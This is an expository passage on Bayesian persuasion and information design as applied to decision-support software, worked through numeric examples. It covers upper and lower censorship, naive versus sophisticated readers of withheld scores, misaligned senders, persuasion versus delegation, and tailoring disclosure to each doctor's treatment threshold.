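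Lower censorship does the reverse, hiding the scores below a cut-off and showing those above it. It is best for the sender, for every distribution of scores, if the value curve is first concave and then convex. A sender that wants less action has such a curve. Suppose an insurer runs the software for a doctor with a threshold of 0.4, who would treat 60% of patients if she saw every score. If the software shows only scores of 0.8 or more, the hidden scores average 0.4. The doctor is then indifferent about treating the patients whose scores are hidden, and if she leaves them untreated, as the insurer prefers, she treats only 20%. Many ordinary alert systems have the same form, including the Korean cardiac-arrest software that alerts staff at a score of 90, though its cut-off presumably reflects the staff's limited time.

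When a tool has only a few possible scores, the best cut-off may fall on one of them, so that the supplier hides that score only some of the time. Suppose a tool gives scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 equally often, and the doctor's threshold is again 0.6. The top three scores average 0.633, so the supplier can hide them all and also hide the lowest score one time in five, chosen at random. The hidden scores then average 0.6, and the doctor treats 80% of patients. A supplier that has to treat equal scores equally must either always show the lowest score, which yields 75%, or always hide it, which yields nothing. *On Monotone Persuasion* (2024) proves that, for S-shaped curves, the best rule that keeps the scores in order and uses no randomness is still upper censorship. Its cut-off falls at the same score as when randomness is allowed, but the rule always shows or always hides that score.

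A show-or-withhold rule can create only one pool, because every withheld score produces the same blank screen. This doesn't lower the supplier's earnings when the value curve is S-shaped, but it can when the receiver has several actions. Suppose the doctor orders a test at a probability of 0.6 and starts treatment straight away at 0.9, and the supplier earns 1 for a test and 3 for a treatment. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the supplier's best rule recommends treatment for scores above 0.8, which average 0.9, and a test for scores between 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.6. This earns it 1.0 per patient. The best show-or-withhold rule hides the scores between 0.3 and 0.9 and earns 0.9. Ginzburg's *Optimal Information Censorship* studies senders who must either reveal or hide each state, and develops a way of finding their best rule directly.

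### Readers who ignore silence

These results assume that the doctor draws the right conclusion from a blank screen. Guo and Spiess's naive reader would keep her prior, which is 0.5 when scores are evenly spread. The table compares this reader with a sophisticated one, who accounts for the rule. Payoffs are per patient, and acting is worth the score minus the threshold.

| Threshold | Scores the software shows | Sophisticated reader acts in | Her payoff | Naive reader acts in | Her payoff |
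|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | all | 40% | 0.08 | 40% | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | below 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.4 | all | 60% | 0.18 | 60% | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 and above | 60% | 0.18 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | none | 100% | 0.10 | 100% | 0.10 |

The supplier's best rule for a sophisticated reader with a threshold of 0.6 fails completely with a naive one. She sees only scores below 0.2 and never treats those patients. When the screen is blank she assumes a score of 0.5, which is also too low for her to treat. If the threshold is 0.4 and the software hides every score below it, a sophisticated reader loses nothing, because she knows that a blank screen means an average of 0.2 and doesn't treat. The naive reader still assumes 0.5, so she makes the opposite mistake and treats everyone.

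Even so, a naive reader never does worse than she would with no software, as long as the scores are calibrated and the rule selects cases by score alone. When she sees a score she takes the best action for it, and when she sees nothing she does what she would have done without the software. She may even do better than a sophisticated reader if the supplier knows which kind of reader it faces. With a threshold of 0.6, a naive doctor treats only patients whose displayed score is at least 0.6, so the supplier's best option is to display all of those scores, and she gets the full 0.08. Under the rule the supplier would choose for a sophisticated doctor, she correctly infers what a blank screen means, treats those patients, and gets 0.

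Hiding bad news from naive doctors raises the treatment rate when their thresholds vary. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the share of doctors who treat equals the probability they hold. Sophisticated doctors hold an average probability of 0.5 under any disclosure rule, so they treat half the time. If the software shows only scores above 0.5, naive doctors hold 0.75 on average when they see a score and 0.5 when they see nothing. Their overall average is 0.625, so they treat 62.5% of the time.

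A supplier may also have to use one rule for both kinds of reader. If half of the doctors are naive and all of them have a threshold of 0.6, full disclosure and the rule that shows only scores below 0.2 both lead to treatment in 40% of cases. The best rule hides scores from about 0.32 to 0.6 and those above about 0.88. Sophisticated doctors then treat 68% of patients and naive ones 28%, an average of 48%. Hiding the highest scores loses some treatments by naive doctors, but those scores do the most to raise the average hidden score, which sophisticated doctors rely on when the screen is blank.

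### How people read silence

Laboratory evidence suggests that many people are closer to the naive reader. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a game in which a sender could disclose or withhold information that the receiver lacked. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, judging by both their actions and their stated beliefs, unless they got repeated feedback. The theory predicts that silence should disappear when senders have no commitment, as in this game. Doctors have a harder task in one respect, because they may never learn what score the software withheld.

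Fréchette and colleagues varied how firmly the sender was bound to an announced rule. In some versions of the game the sender could lie, and in others it could only tell the truth or stay silent. Receivers responded more to what the sender had committed to when the commitment was stronger, as the theory predicts. But even with full commitment, senders who could not lie revealed more than was best for them. Fréchette and colleagues explain this partly by "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders behaved as if they had no commitment and so failed to use silence to their advantage. A supplier that tunes a cut-off on sales data can find the profitable one without understanding commitment, so receivers probably can't rely on software to make the same mistake.

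Neither experiment involved AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people made a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI that either always advised or sometimes abstained. The researchers told participants that the abstaining AI advised selectively, but they withheld its advice at random and kept the quality of the advice equal in both groups. Participants would therefore have been wrong to infer anything about a particular decision from the AI's silence.

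Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they saw when the AI sometimes abstained, while other participants tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of reconciling the AI's recommendations with one's own judgment. Abstention appeared to reduce that effort for the self-rated experts. These experts also accepted less advice as the task went on, but abstention reduced this decline.

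The show-or-withhold models cannot represent such an effect, because in them a displayed score of 0.7 leads to a posterior of 0.7 no matter how often the screen is blank in other cases. If a blank screen also changes how people treat the next recommendation, a designer who calculates only what silence reveals about the current case will predict the wrong number of actions. The experiment did not measure what participants inferred from silence, so it cannot show whether they were naive or sophisticated.

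### Choosing which facts to show

Software can also withhold information by showing only some of the facts about a case. In Guo and Spiess's model, the software knows every feature of a case and can display at most a fixed number of them. The reader guesses the others and then acts. In the basic version, the designer and the reader both want to minimize the squared error of these guesses.

Unlike a calibrated score, a true fact can make a naive reader's estimates worse. In a medical version of one of their examples, a patient is equally likely to have infection A, infection B or neither, and nobody has both. The software can display one test result. For a patient with neither infection, it could truthfully display "no A". A naive reader would then raise her probability of B from one third to one half, and her squared error would be 1/4. With a blank screen, she would keep one third for each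 infection, and her squared error would be 2/9. So for her the software should display nothing for these patients and the positive result for everyone else. A sophisticated reader makes no errors under this rule, because she knows that a blank screen means neither infection.

In other cases, a rule that works well for one kind of reader works badly for the other. Suppose the first of two facts is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, all four combinations are equally likely, and the software can show only one fact. It shows the first if their sum is odd and the second otherwise. A sophisticated reader who sees that the first fact is 1 knows that the sum is odd, so the second must be 0. She can work out the hidden fact in the other three cases too. A naive reader guesses the average for the hidden fact, so her mean squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the software always showed the second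 fact. Replacing the 9 with larger odd numbers widens this gap without limit.

A policy that is best for a naive reader can also fail a sophisticated one. If each fact is either 0 or 9, no policy serves a naive reader better than always showing the first fact. A sophisticated reader has an error of 20.25 under that policy, but she would have no error if the software showed the first fact when the two match and the second when they differ.

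Rules for sophisticated readers are also harder to compute. If the software starts to show a certain fact in one case, a sophisticated reader will infer something different when she sees that fact in other cases, so the designer has to choose the rule for all cases at once. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule for such a reader is NP-hard, even when all features are yes-or-no and the software can show only one. This means that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. A naive reader's response to a display does not depend on what the software does in other cases, so the designer can take each case separately, try every permitted selection and keep the best. This is practical as long as the number of displayed facts is small.

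When features are independent and yes-or-no, the best rule for a naive reader is to show the facts that differ most from what she would expect. Suppose a case has 1,000 features, each present with probability 0.2, and the software can show 100. If it always shows the same 100, either kind of reader has a total squared error of about 144 on the rest. If it goes down a fixed list and shows the first 100 features that are present, a naive reader's error falls to about 96. A sophisticated reader's falls to about 80, because she knows that every feature the software skipped is absent. Guo and Spiess also prove that showing the most surprising facts stays close to optimal for a naive reader if the features are only weakly related, so that learning some of them barely changes her estimate of the others.

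They tested several such rules on survey data for 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Simulated naive readers saw some of 43 features and had to estimate the home's value and its other features. On a scale where showing nothing gives an error of 1, the best fixed list of ten features that they tried gave 0.385, and a rule that picked ten for each home gave 0.160. Showing all 43 gave 0.236, and a rule that stopped when another feature would not help gave 0.132, with a median of 25 features per home. Part of the advantage over showing everything arises because the software knew each home's actual value when it chose the features and could pick ones that steered the reader towards it. A real system would have only an estimate of that value.

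Guo and Spiess recommend designing for the naive reader. A sophisticated reader does at least as well as a naive one under any rule, so the rule that is best for the naive reader also gives the best guarantee when the designer doesn't know which kind of reader it has. This argument relies on the designer and reader sharing a goal. The supplier in the treatment example would choose different rules for the two kinds of reader, and the sophisticated doctor would do worse than the naive one.

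A reader who draws conclusions from what the software leaves out needs an accurate idea of how often each kind of case occurs, as well as the selection rule. Guo and Spiess simulated readers who took the rule into account. On data generated from the model these readers used for their inferences, their error with three features per home was 0.107, against 0.275 for naive readers. On the real homes they did slightly worse than naive readers, at 0.264 against 0.249. Guo and Spiess attribute this to the difference between the real housing market and the bell-curve model behind the readers' inferences.

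## When the sender and the receiver want different decisions

A supplier that cares only about its fee for each treatment is an extreme case. Hospitals, insurers and most developers also care about the patient, but they may want treatment to start at a different probability than the doctor does. How much the doctor loses by following their advice depends on how far apart the two thresholds are.

Kamenica and Gentzkow give the sender and the receiver separate payoffs for every combination of action and state, so the same action in the same state can be worth different amounts to them. Some of these differences have no effect on advice. For example, if the supplier also collects a fixed licence fee for each patient, treated or not, no advice rule changes its fee income. For a yes-or-no decision, only each side's gain from acting rather than not acting matters.

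People can also disagree about a patient because they hold different beliefs. Suppose a developer and a doctor would both treat when the probability is at least 0.6, but the doctor thinks the software exaggerates and reads its 0.7 as 0.5. She doesn't treat the patient and the developer would, although their payoffs are identical. Evidence about the software's record could settle this disagreement, but not one between a doctor who wants to treat from 0.6 and a supplier that wants to treat from 0.4. They can agree that the patient's probability is 0.5 and still want different decisions.

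Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study senders and receivers who start from different beliefs. In one example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put more effort into a policy. The bureaucrat's effort rises with how well he expects the policy to work, but at a decreasing rate. If both start from the same prior, the politician's payoff is concave in the bureaucrat's belief, and no trial of the policy can benefit her. But a politician who is more optimistic than the bureaucrat expects a fair trial to raise his estimate on average, so she may gain from running one with the same payoffs. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume a shared prior, so conflict in their model can come only from payoffs.

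### When both want the same thing

A sender should tell a receiver everything if the two have the same payoffs and the receiver follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the software sends a doctor the same signal for several different scores. If she saw the scores instead, she would do at least as well, because she could still work out which signal the software would have sent and act on that alone. Since the sender has the same payoffs, it would do at least as well too.

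Economists call the pooled signal a garbling of the scores. Blackwell's theorem shows that the argument also works in reverse. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three equivalent conditions on two signals: the first is a garbling of the second, the second allows every strategy that the first allows, and every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with the second as with the first, whatever her prior and payoffs.

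The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) outline a proof of the harder direction. If signal B is not a garbling of signal A, some strategy is possible only with B, and one can construct payoffs that reward that strategy enough for an agent to prefer B to A.

A receiver can do equally well with less than full information. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a doctor with a threshold of 0.6 gains 0.08 per patient from either the scores or the labels "0.6 or more" and "below 0.6". A doctor with a threshold of 0.8 would gain 0.02 from the scores but nothing from the labels, because the patients labelled "0.6 or more" average exactly 0.8. A sender who doesn't know the doctor's threshold should therefore show the score.

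The theorem also requires the receiver to take the best action at every belief. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) points out that more information can hurt people who don't. For example, a doctor may think treatment is worthwhile at beliefs of 0.6 or higher but treat out of habit at 0.4 or higher. She rightly does not treat a patient at 0.3. If a test moves such patients to 0.5 or 0.1 with equal probability, she treats half of them, with a loss of 0.1 for each patient treated. For similar reasons, a sender who wants good decisions may still withhold advice that would lead people to decide worse, or that would stop them from looking for their own evidence.

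### A sender who gets a bonus for action

In the earlier example, scores are evenly spread and the doctor gains the score minus 0.6 from treating. The sender's interests diverge moderately from the doctor's if the sender gets the same payoff plus a bonus $b$ whenever she treats. The sender then wants treatment for every score of at least $0.6 - b$.

It can get exactly that by displaying "treat" for those scores and "don't treat" for the rest. The average score in the "treat" group is $0.8 - b/2$, which is at least 0.6 as long as $b$ is no more than 0.4. The other group averages less than 0.6, so the doctor follows both messages. No rule could serve the sender better, since every patient gets the decision the sender would have made itself. The doctor's payoff is

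$\int_{0.6-b}^{1} (s-0.6)\,ds = 0.08 - \dfrac{b^2}{2}.$

| Bonus for treating | Sender wants treatment from | Patients treated | Doctor's payoff | Sender's payoff | Sender's payoff if it shows every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
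| 0.6 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The doctor's loss grows with the square of the bonus, so she loses very little when the bonus is small. At a bonus of 0.1, she loses 0.005 of the 0.08 the software could have given her. At 0.4 she loses all of it, and a larger bonus makes no further difference. A sender with a bonus of 0.6 wants every patient treated, but the doctor would stop following a "treat" message that covered more than the top 80% of patients.

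The sender can get the decisions it wants without hiding much. At a bonus of 0.2, it could show every score except those between 0.4 and 0.8. The hidden scores average 0.6, so the doctor treats when the screen is blank, and every patient gets the same decision as under the "treat" message. But an average of 0.6 leaves her indifferent, and a doctor with a threshold of 0.65 would not treat. The "treat" message would persuade that doctor too, because it covers all scores from 0.4 up, which average 0.7. A sender that is unsure of the threshold therefore has a reason to hide more than it otherwise would.

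The negative bonuses in the table belong to senders who want fewer treatments, such as insurers. These senders always get what they want here, because the doctor wouldn't treat anyone without advice. If the sender wants treatment only from a score of 0.8, the "don't treat" group has an average score of 0.4, and if it wants no treatment at all, the average is 0.5. Both are below the doctor's threshold, so she follows the advice. With a threshold of 0.4, she would treat everyone by default, and a sender who wants more treatment would always get what it wants.

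For bonuses under 0.6, the sender and the doctor disagree only because the scores leave doubt about who is ill. A sender with a bonus of 0.4 loses 0.2 when the doctor treats a patient who is certainly well. If the software could identify ill patients without error, both would want to treat all ill patients and no others, so the sender would disclose everything. The doctor's payoff would then rise from 0 to 0.2, whereas she gained nothing from better software when the supplier cared only about its fee.

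### When the doctor knows something the software doesn't

In these examples the doctor has no information of her own and makes every decision. In practice she has examined the patient, and the hospital may be able to decide without her. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) compares choosing what a biased decision-maker learns (persuasion) with choosing which decisions she may make (delegation). Giving her more information or discretion makes better use of the facts but weakens control over her. The paper proves that a broad class of persuasion problems is equivalent to a broad class of delegation problems.

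*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an organisation that uses both persuasion and delegation. Its motivating example is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. The system automatically selects reports with high enough scores, and a social worker decides on the rest. Xu assumes that the social worker has contextual knowledge the algorithm lacks, but investigates too little because investigating is a burden to him. The model therefore judges decisions by the organisation's payoffs and treats the social worker's payoffs as misaligned with them.

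The organisation first designs the algorithm, up to some maximum accuracy. It then sees the algorithm's signal for a case and either decides the case itself or hands it to the human, who also has a private finding. Xu calls the range between the organisation's and the human's action thresholds the disagreement interval. Handing over a case is strictly better for the organisation only if one possible finding would take the human's probability below this interval and the other would take it above. The organisation would then agree with the human's decision either way.

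Suppose a hospital wants patients treated if their probability of illness is at least 0.5, but its doctor wants to treat them only if it is at least two thirds. There are 240 patients, half of them ill, and the doctor's examination is right three times in four. Without software, she treats the 120 patients with a positive finding, 90 of whom are ill.

The most accurate software available gives 80 patients a score of 0.8 and 160 patients a score of 0.35. At 0.35, a positive finding raises the doctor's probability to 0.62, which is enough for the hospital but not for her, so she treats none of the 160. The hospital cannot see her findings and would not treat these patients on a score of 0.35 alone. At 0.8, a negative finding lowers her probability to 0.57, which is also in the disagreement interval. If she decides, she leaves 28 of the 80 untreated, including 16 who are ill, so the hospital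 would rather make the decision itself and treat all 80.

Xu's best signal here is less accurate. The software displays 0.8 for only 60 of the 80 patients and pools the other 20 with the 160. The average score in the pooled group is then 0.4, so a positive finding raises the doctor's estimated probability of illness to exactly two thirds, and she treats. The table gives each arrangement's payoff to the hospital (ill patients treated minus well patients treated) and to the doctor (ill patients treated minus twice the well patients treated).

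| Arrangement | Ill patients treated | Well patients treated | Value to the hospital | Value to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software, doctor decides | 90 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Most accurate software, doctor always decides | 48 | 4 | 44 | 40 |
| Most accurate software, hospital decides at 0.8 | 64 | 16 | 48 | 32 |
| Hospital's best software, hospital decides at 0.8 | 102 | 39 | 63 | 24 |

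The first three rows illustrate two of Xu's results. Requiring a human decision in every case can be worse than letting the organisation act on some scores, and the most accurate algorithm can be worse than having no algorithm. The hospital cannot solve the problem by treating the 80 patients itself and hiding the score of the others, because a doctor who knows the rule would infer from being asked to decide that the score is 0.35.

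A better-informed doctor can also leave the hospital worse off if she has to decide every case. With no finding of her own, she would treat all 80 patients at 0.8, which is worth 48 to the hospital. With a finding that is right three times in four, the value falls to 44. If her finding were always right, she would treat all 120 ill patients and nobody else, for a value of 120. Xu shows that this problem disappears if the organisation can take the decision back.

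These results show that harm is possible, but whether it occurs depends on the numbers. If the software gave half the patients scores of 0.9 and the other half scores of 0.1, the hospital would want to use every score and would get a value of 96. According to Xu, very weak algorithms are harmless because they don't change the human's decisions, and very strong ones are harmless because the two sides tend to agree when the evidence is nearly conclusive.

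"Worse" in Xu's results means worse for the organisation. The hospital is right to work around the doctor's higher threshold if it reflects laziness. But if it reflects how patients feel about the treatment's side effects, the software that is best for the hospital is the worst of the four arrangements for patients. The model takes both thresholds as given, so it cannot show which is right.

Xu suggests that this kind of divergence explains why people with algorithmic help often do no better than the algorithm alone. He cites a 2021 experiment by Maia Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose antidepressants no more accurately with the software's help. The explanation is plausible, but Xu does not test it, and the result would be the same if the clinicians had simply ignored the software. Xu also reads the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee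 high-risk systems, as a duty to hand every decision to a person. That is a strict reading, since a person who can overrule the software only in some cases is arguably still overseeing it.

### Closer goals do not always mean more disclosure

In the bonus example, the sender can reveal more as its goals move closer to the doctor's. At a bonus of 0.4 it has to hide scores from 0.2 to 1, on both sides of her threshold, but at 0.2 it only has to hide those from 0.4 to 0.8. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, unlike in earlier models of strategic communication, a sender may reveal either more or less when the receiver's preferences move closer to its own, though it is never worse off. The sender gains more from informing a receiver who will use the information as it would. But a receiver who is already inclined to agree needs less persuading, which is why the fee-earning supplier shows some scores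 to a doctor with a threshold of 0.6 and none to a doctor with a threshold of 0.5.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a lobbyist can fund a study for a politician. The best policy is a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1, which the politician wants to match. The lobbyist's ideal is $\alpha\omega + (1-\alpha)\omega^*$, where $\omega^*$ is a fixed extreme policy above 1. If $m$ is the politician's expectation of $\omega$ after the study, the study can change the lobbyist's expected payoff only through the term $(2\alpha-1)m^2$. This term is convex when $\alpha$ is above one half, so the lobbyist funds a study that reveals everything. Below one half it is concave, and the lobbyist funds no study. A more extreme $\omega^*$ makes the lobbyist unhappier with the average policy but doesn't change this choice, because the average is the same whatever the study reveals.

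Adding a multiple $\rho$ of the receiver's payoff to the sender's own always makes the value curve more convex in Curello and Sinander's sense, and by their result the sender then never switches to a strictly less informative rule. But the sender may not change its rule at all. A supplier that earns a fee of 1 per treatment and adds $\rho$ times the doctor's payoff makes the same choices as a sender with a bonus of $1/\rho$. Until $\rho$ reaches 2.5, the bonus is at least 0.4 and the doctor's payoff stays at 0. At $\rho = 5$, the doctor's payoff is 0.06. A supplier with a moderate concern for patients could therefore give the same advice as one with none.

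Curello and Sinander's result can fail if the sender cares most about the receiver when she is doing badly. Suppose a developer cares only about the doctor's gains, and values each message by the square root of what she expects to gain after reading it. It would rather give her moderate prospects often than excellent prospects occasionally. With evenly spread scores, its best rule pools all scores above about 0.47. The doctor treats those patients, and her average payoff falls from 0.08 to 0.071.

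### Choosing the sender's objective

A prosecutor wants convictions whatever anyone else prefers, but developers choose what an AI system optimises. They could require full disclosure by heavily penalising the system for withholding anything. On this view, Bayesian persuasion addresses the wrong problem, because its models assume truthful reporting, and getting an AI system to report truthfully is the difficult part.

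This objection is largely right if the AI system itself is the sender and its output is a single score, because displaying the number a model has computed is easy and a hospital can require it in the contract. But the sender is whoever designs the advice rule, and a company that earns a fee per treatment chooses the system's objective with that fee in mind. The company's payoffs still differ from the doctor's, and a better objective helps only if someone is both able and willing to impose it.

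A supplier required to show every score could also build a model with less informative scores. The clinic software that displays only "0" and "0.5" complies with this requirement. To enforce full disclosure, a hospital would need to know what scores the same patient data could have produced. And a system that draws on thousands of facts in a patient's record can't show them all to a busy doctor, so somebody has to choose which to show, and that person's payoffs again affect what the doctor sees. In Xu's model, the organisation itself might oppose full disclosure because it expects better decisions without it.

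Competition among AI systems may be an alternative to giving one system the right objective. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses a persuasion model to study a person who consults several AI systems with different goals. Under a condition called approximate market alignment, she can do as well as she would with one perfectly aligned system.

In the bonus example, suppose a supplier with a bonus of 0.2 and an insurer with a bonus of −0.2 both know the scores and advise the doctor. If she treats a pooled group that includes patients scoring below 0.6, the insurer gains by revealing those scores. If she does not treat a group that includes patients scoring above 0.6, the supplier gains by revealing those. She therefore makes the decisions she would make with full disclosure and gets the full 0.08. Two suppliers that earn fees for treatment would not correct each other, because neither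 would gain by revealing that a patient recommended for treatment had scored 0.5.

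## What the sender gains by knowing the individual

A supplier that hides every score above 0.2 can get a doctor with a threshold of 0.6 to treat 80% of her patients, but under the same rule a slightly more reluctant doctor treats nobody. A supplier that shows every doctor the same information therefore has to compromise.

Suppose scores are still spread evenly from 0 to 1, and thresholds are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, so that they average 0.6. At a posterior $p$ of 0.2 or more, the share of doctors who treat is $(p-0.2)/0.8$. Below 0.2 it is zero. This share is the supplier's value curve, and it is convex, so no common rule, meaning one that is the same for every doctor, does better than full disclosure. The share of patients treated is then

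$\int_{0.2}^{1} \dfrac{p-0.2}{0.8}\,dp = 0.4.$

Some other rules tie with full disclosure. If the software hides all scores above 0.2, doctors see no score for 80% of patients. Half the doctors treat these patients, so 40% of all patients are again treated. But doctors do better under full disclosure, with an average payoff of 0.107 compared with 0.08 when the software hides those scores.

Now suppose the supplier knows each doctor's threshold $t$ and fits the rule to it. Doctors with thresholds up to 0.5 treat everyone if the software stays silent, because the average score is 0.5. For the others, the supplier hides the scores above $2t-1$, and they treat a share $2(1-t)$ of their patients. The overall share is

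$\dfrac{1}{0.8}\left(0.3 + \int_{0.5}^{1} 2(1-t)\,dt\right) = \dfrac{0.3 + 0.25}{0.8} \approx 0.69.$

The doctors' average payoff falls to 0.056, which is what they would get with no software at all.

Partial knowledge helps the supplier too. If it knows only that a doctor's threshold is in the lower half of the range, between 0.2 and 0.6, it can hide the scores above 0.2, and she treats 80% of her patients. For a doctor in the upper half, no policy does better than showing every score, and such doctors treat 20% of their patients on average.

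| What the supplier knows about the threshold | Patients treated | Doctors' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 0.107 |
| Which half of the range it is in | 50% | 0.093 |
| Which quarter of the range it is in | 57.5% | 0.082 |
| Its exact value | 69% | 0.056 |

When several rules are equally good for the supplier, the table assumes that the supplier chooses the most informative one. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2019) also find, more generally, that a sender censors more when it is more certain about the receiver's preferences.

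### How the spread of thresholds shapes the common rule

Evenly spread thresholds are a borderline case. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, work out what happens for other spreads. Their sender earns 1 whenever the receiver acts, plus $\rho$ times the receiver's own payoff. If $g(t)$ is the density of thresholds, the best common rule depends on the sign of

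$g'(t) + \rho\, g(t).$

If this is positive at every threshold, full disclosure is best for the sender whatever the distribution of scores. If it is negative at every threshold, disclosing nothing is best.

Suppose the software pools a score slightly below $p$ with an equally common score slightly above it. Doctors with thresholds just below $p$ now treat both kinds of patient instead of only the higher-scoring kind, and doctors with thresholds just above $p$ treat neither. If the density falls as thresholds rise, there are more doctors just below $p$ than just above it, so the supplier gains treatments. But pooling also gives the doctors less information, which matters to the supplier in proportion to $\rho$.

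If the density falls exponentially, in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$, the expression has the same sign as $\rho - \lambda$ everywhere. The supplier therefore shows everything if $\rho$, the weight it puts on the doctors, is above $\lambda$, and nothing if it is below. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that exponential densities, including the even spread, are the only ones for which the best choice is always full disclosure or none. If the density is log-concave (its logarithm is concave), as a bell curve is, the sender shows the scores below some cut-off and hides the rest.

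Uncertainty about thresholds also makes the sender's goodwill matter more. When the supplier knew that the doctor's threshold was 0.6, it could add her payoff to its own with a weight of up to 2.5 and still give her advice that was worth nothing to her. When thresholds have a log-concave distribution, Kolotilin and colleagues show that any increase in the weight raises the cut-off above which the sender hides scores, as long as it was already showing some scores and hiding others. In the earlier example with thresholds clustered around 0.5, a supplier that ignores the doctors' payoff hides scores above 0.25. If it gives their payoff the same weight as its fee, it hides only those above about 0.42.

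### Asking people for their thresholds

A supplier that doesn't know the doctors' thresholds could ask each doctor to enter hers on a settings page, and then have the software recommend treatment according to the rule fitted to that number. If a doctor whose threshold is 0.6 enters 0.6, the software recommends treatment for scores above 0.2, and her payoff is 0. She does better by entering 0.8, because the software then recommends treatment only for scores above 0.6, which is exactly when she wants to treat, and she gets the full 0.08. Every doctor can do the same by entering the number halfway between her threshold and 1. They then all make the same decisions as under full disclosure, and 40% of patients get treated.

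Kolotilin and colleagues prove that no scheme that asks doctors for their thresholds can beat the best common rule, if the receiver chooses between two actions, her threshold is unrelated to the state, and payoffs are linear in the state. Giving slightly better information to doctors who admit to low thresholds, for example, would not help the sender beat that rule. The proof uses a doctor's expected payoff as a function of her threshold. For any threshold she reports and any way she responds to the recommendations, this function is a straight line. She picks the best line for her true threshold, so the resulting curve is convex, and it must lie between the curves for no disclosure and full disclosure. Any curve of this kind can be produced by a common rule. The slope of the curve determines how often each doctor treats, so two schemes with the same curve are worth the same to the sender.

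They apply the result to a government that censors the media. Readers differ in how favourably they view the government. According to the theorem, the censor gains nothing by restricting each reader to a single outlet of their choice.

*Optimal Discriminatory Disclosure* (Guo, Li and Shi, 2019) gives a related result about a seller whose buyers start out with different information about what a product is worth to them. If the seller can't charge them different prices, it can't raise its maximum revenue by showing them different information.

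The equivalence fails when the receiver has more than two actions. For a doctor who can treat, test or wait, a questionnaire might therefore achieve something a common rule can't.

For yes-or-no decisions, then, the extra 29 percentage points in the example come from information about doctors that they can't misreport. Software that logs every score and decision could estimate a doctor's threshold within a few hundred cases if she behaves consistently. A doctor who knew this would have a reason to treat less often than she would like while the software was learning, just as she had a reason to enter 0.8. But she would then have to make treatment decisions she disagrees with, whereas entering a false number has no such drawback, so past decisions are probably better evidence than answers to a questionnaire.

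### Receivers with their own evidence about the state

So far the doctors have differed in what they want. They may also have evidence about the state, which makes them harder to persuade in some cases and easier in others.

Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, use the example of a shopping platform that wants a customer to buy a product. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and her payoff from buying is the quality minus 0.75. If she has no evidence of her own, the platform tells her only whether quality is above 0.5. Products above 0.5 have an average quality of 0.75, so she buys half the time and gains nothing on average.

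Now suppose she also has a hint, which is either encouraging or discouraging. The probability that it is encouraging equals the product's quality. The platform doesn't see the hint. Its best rule, which one can calculate from Guo and Shmaya's conditions, uses three messages:

- For qualities between about 0.66 and 0.88, the message persuades her to buy whichever hint she has.
- For qualities between about 0.45 and 0.66, and for those above 0.88, the platform sends a vaguer message that persuades her only if her hint is encouraging.
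- For qualities below 0.45, she doesn't buy.

The platform puts the best products in the vague group because they make the vague message more attractive to customers with encouraging hints. A customer looking at an excellent product almost certainly has an encouraging hint, so she will buy it anyway. Guo and Shmaya prove that this nested structure is best whenever higher quality makes a more optimistic receiver more likely. They also show that the platform could not do better by asking the customer about her hint and tailoring the message to her answer.

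The hint protects her only slightly. She buys about 45% of the time instead of 50%, and her average payoff is 0.004. Under full disclosure, she would buy 25% of the time and her average payoff would be 0.031.

### Speaking only after a provisional judgement

Software can also collect information about the person by asking for a provisional decision before it shows anything. Suppose a doctor with a threshold of 0.6 decides to treat in half of all cases when she has no advice, her decisions are unrelated to the score, and she follows any score she is shown. The supplier sets the software to show the score only when she has said "no" and the score is 0.6 or more. She then treats the half she said "yes" to and the 40% of the other half with scores of 0.6 or more, which is 70% of all cases.

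| When the software shows a score | Patients treated | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | −0.05 |
| Always | 40% | 0.08 |
| After a "no", if the score is 0.6 or more | 70% | −0.01 |
| After a "yes", if the score is below 0.6 | 20% | 0.04 |

Every score on the screen is true, and she is right to change her mind each time she does. The supplier's rule corrects all her mistaken refusals and none of her mistaken treatments. An insurer would choose the rule in the last row, which does the opposite.

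Explaining the supplier's rule to her does not change the result. After a "yes", the screen is always blank, whether the score is 0.1 or 0.9, so she learns nothing about the score and has no reason to reconsider. After a "no", a blank screen means the score is below 0.6, which supports her decision.

However, a strict Bayesian would not behave like this doctor. If her provisional decisions are unrelated to the score, she should realise that the average patient scores 0.5 and treat nobody without advice. The example works only if the doctor overrates her unaided judgement. But a similar rule also works on a doctor who makes no mistake, if her provisional answer reflects what she wants for this particular patient.

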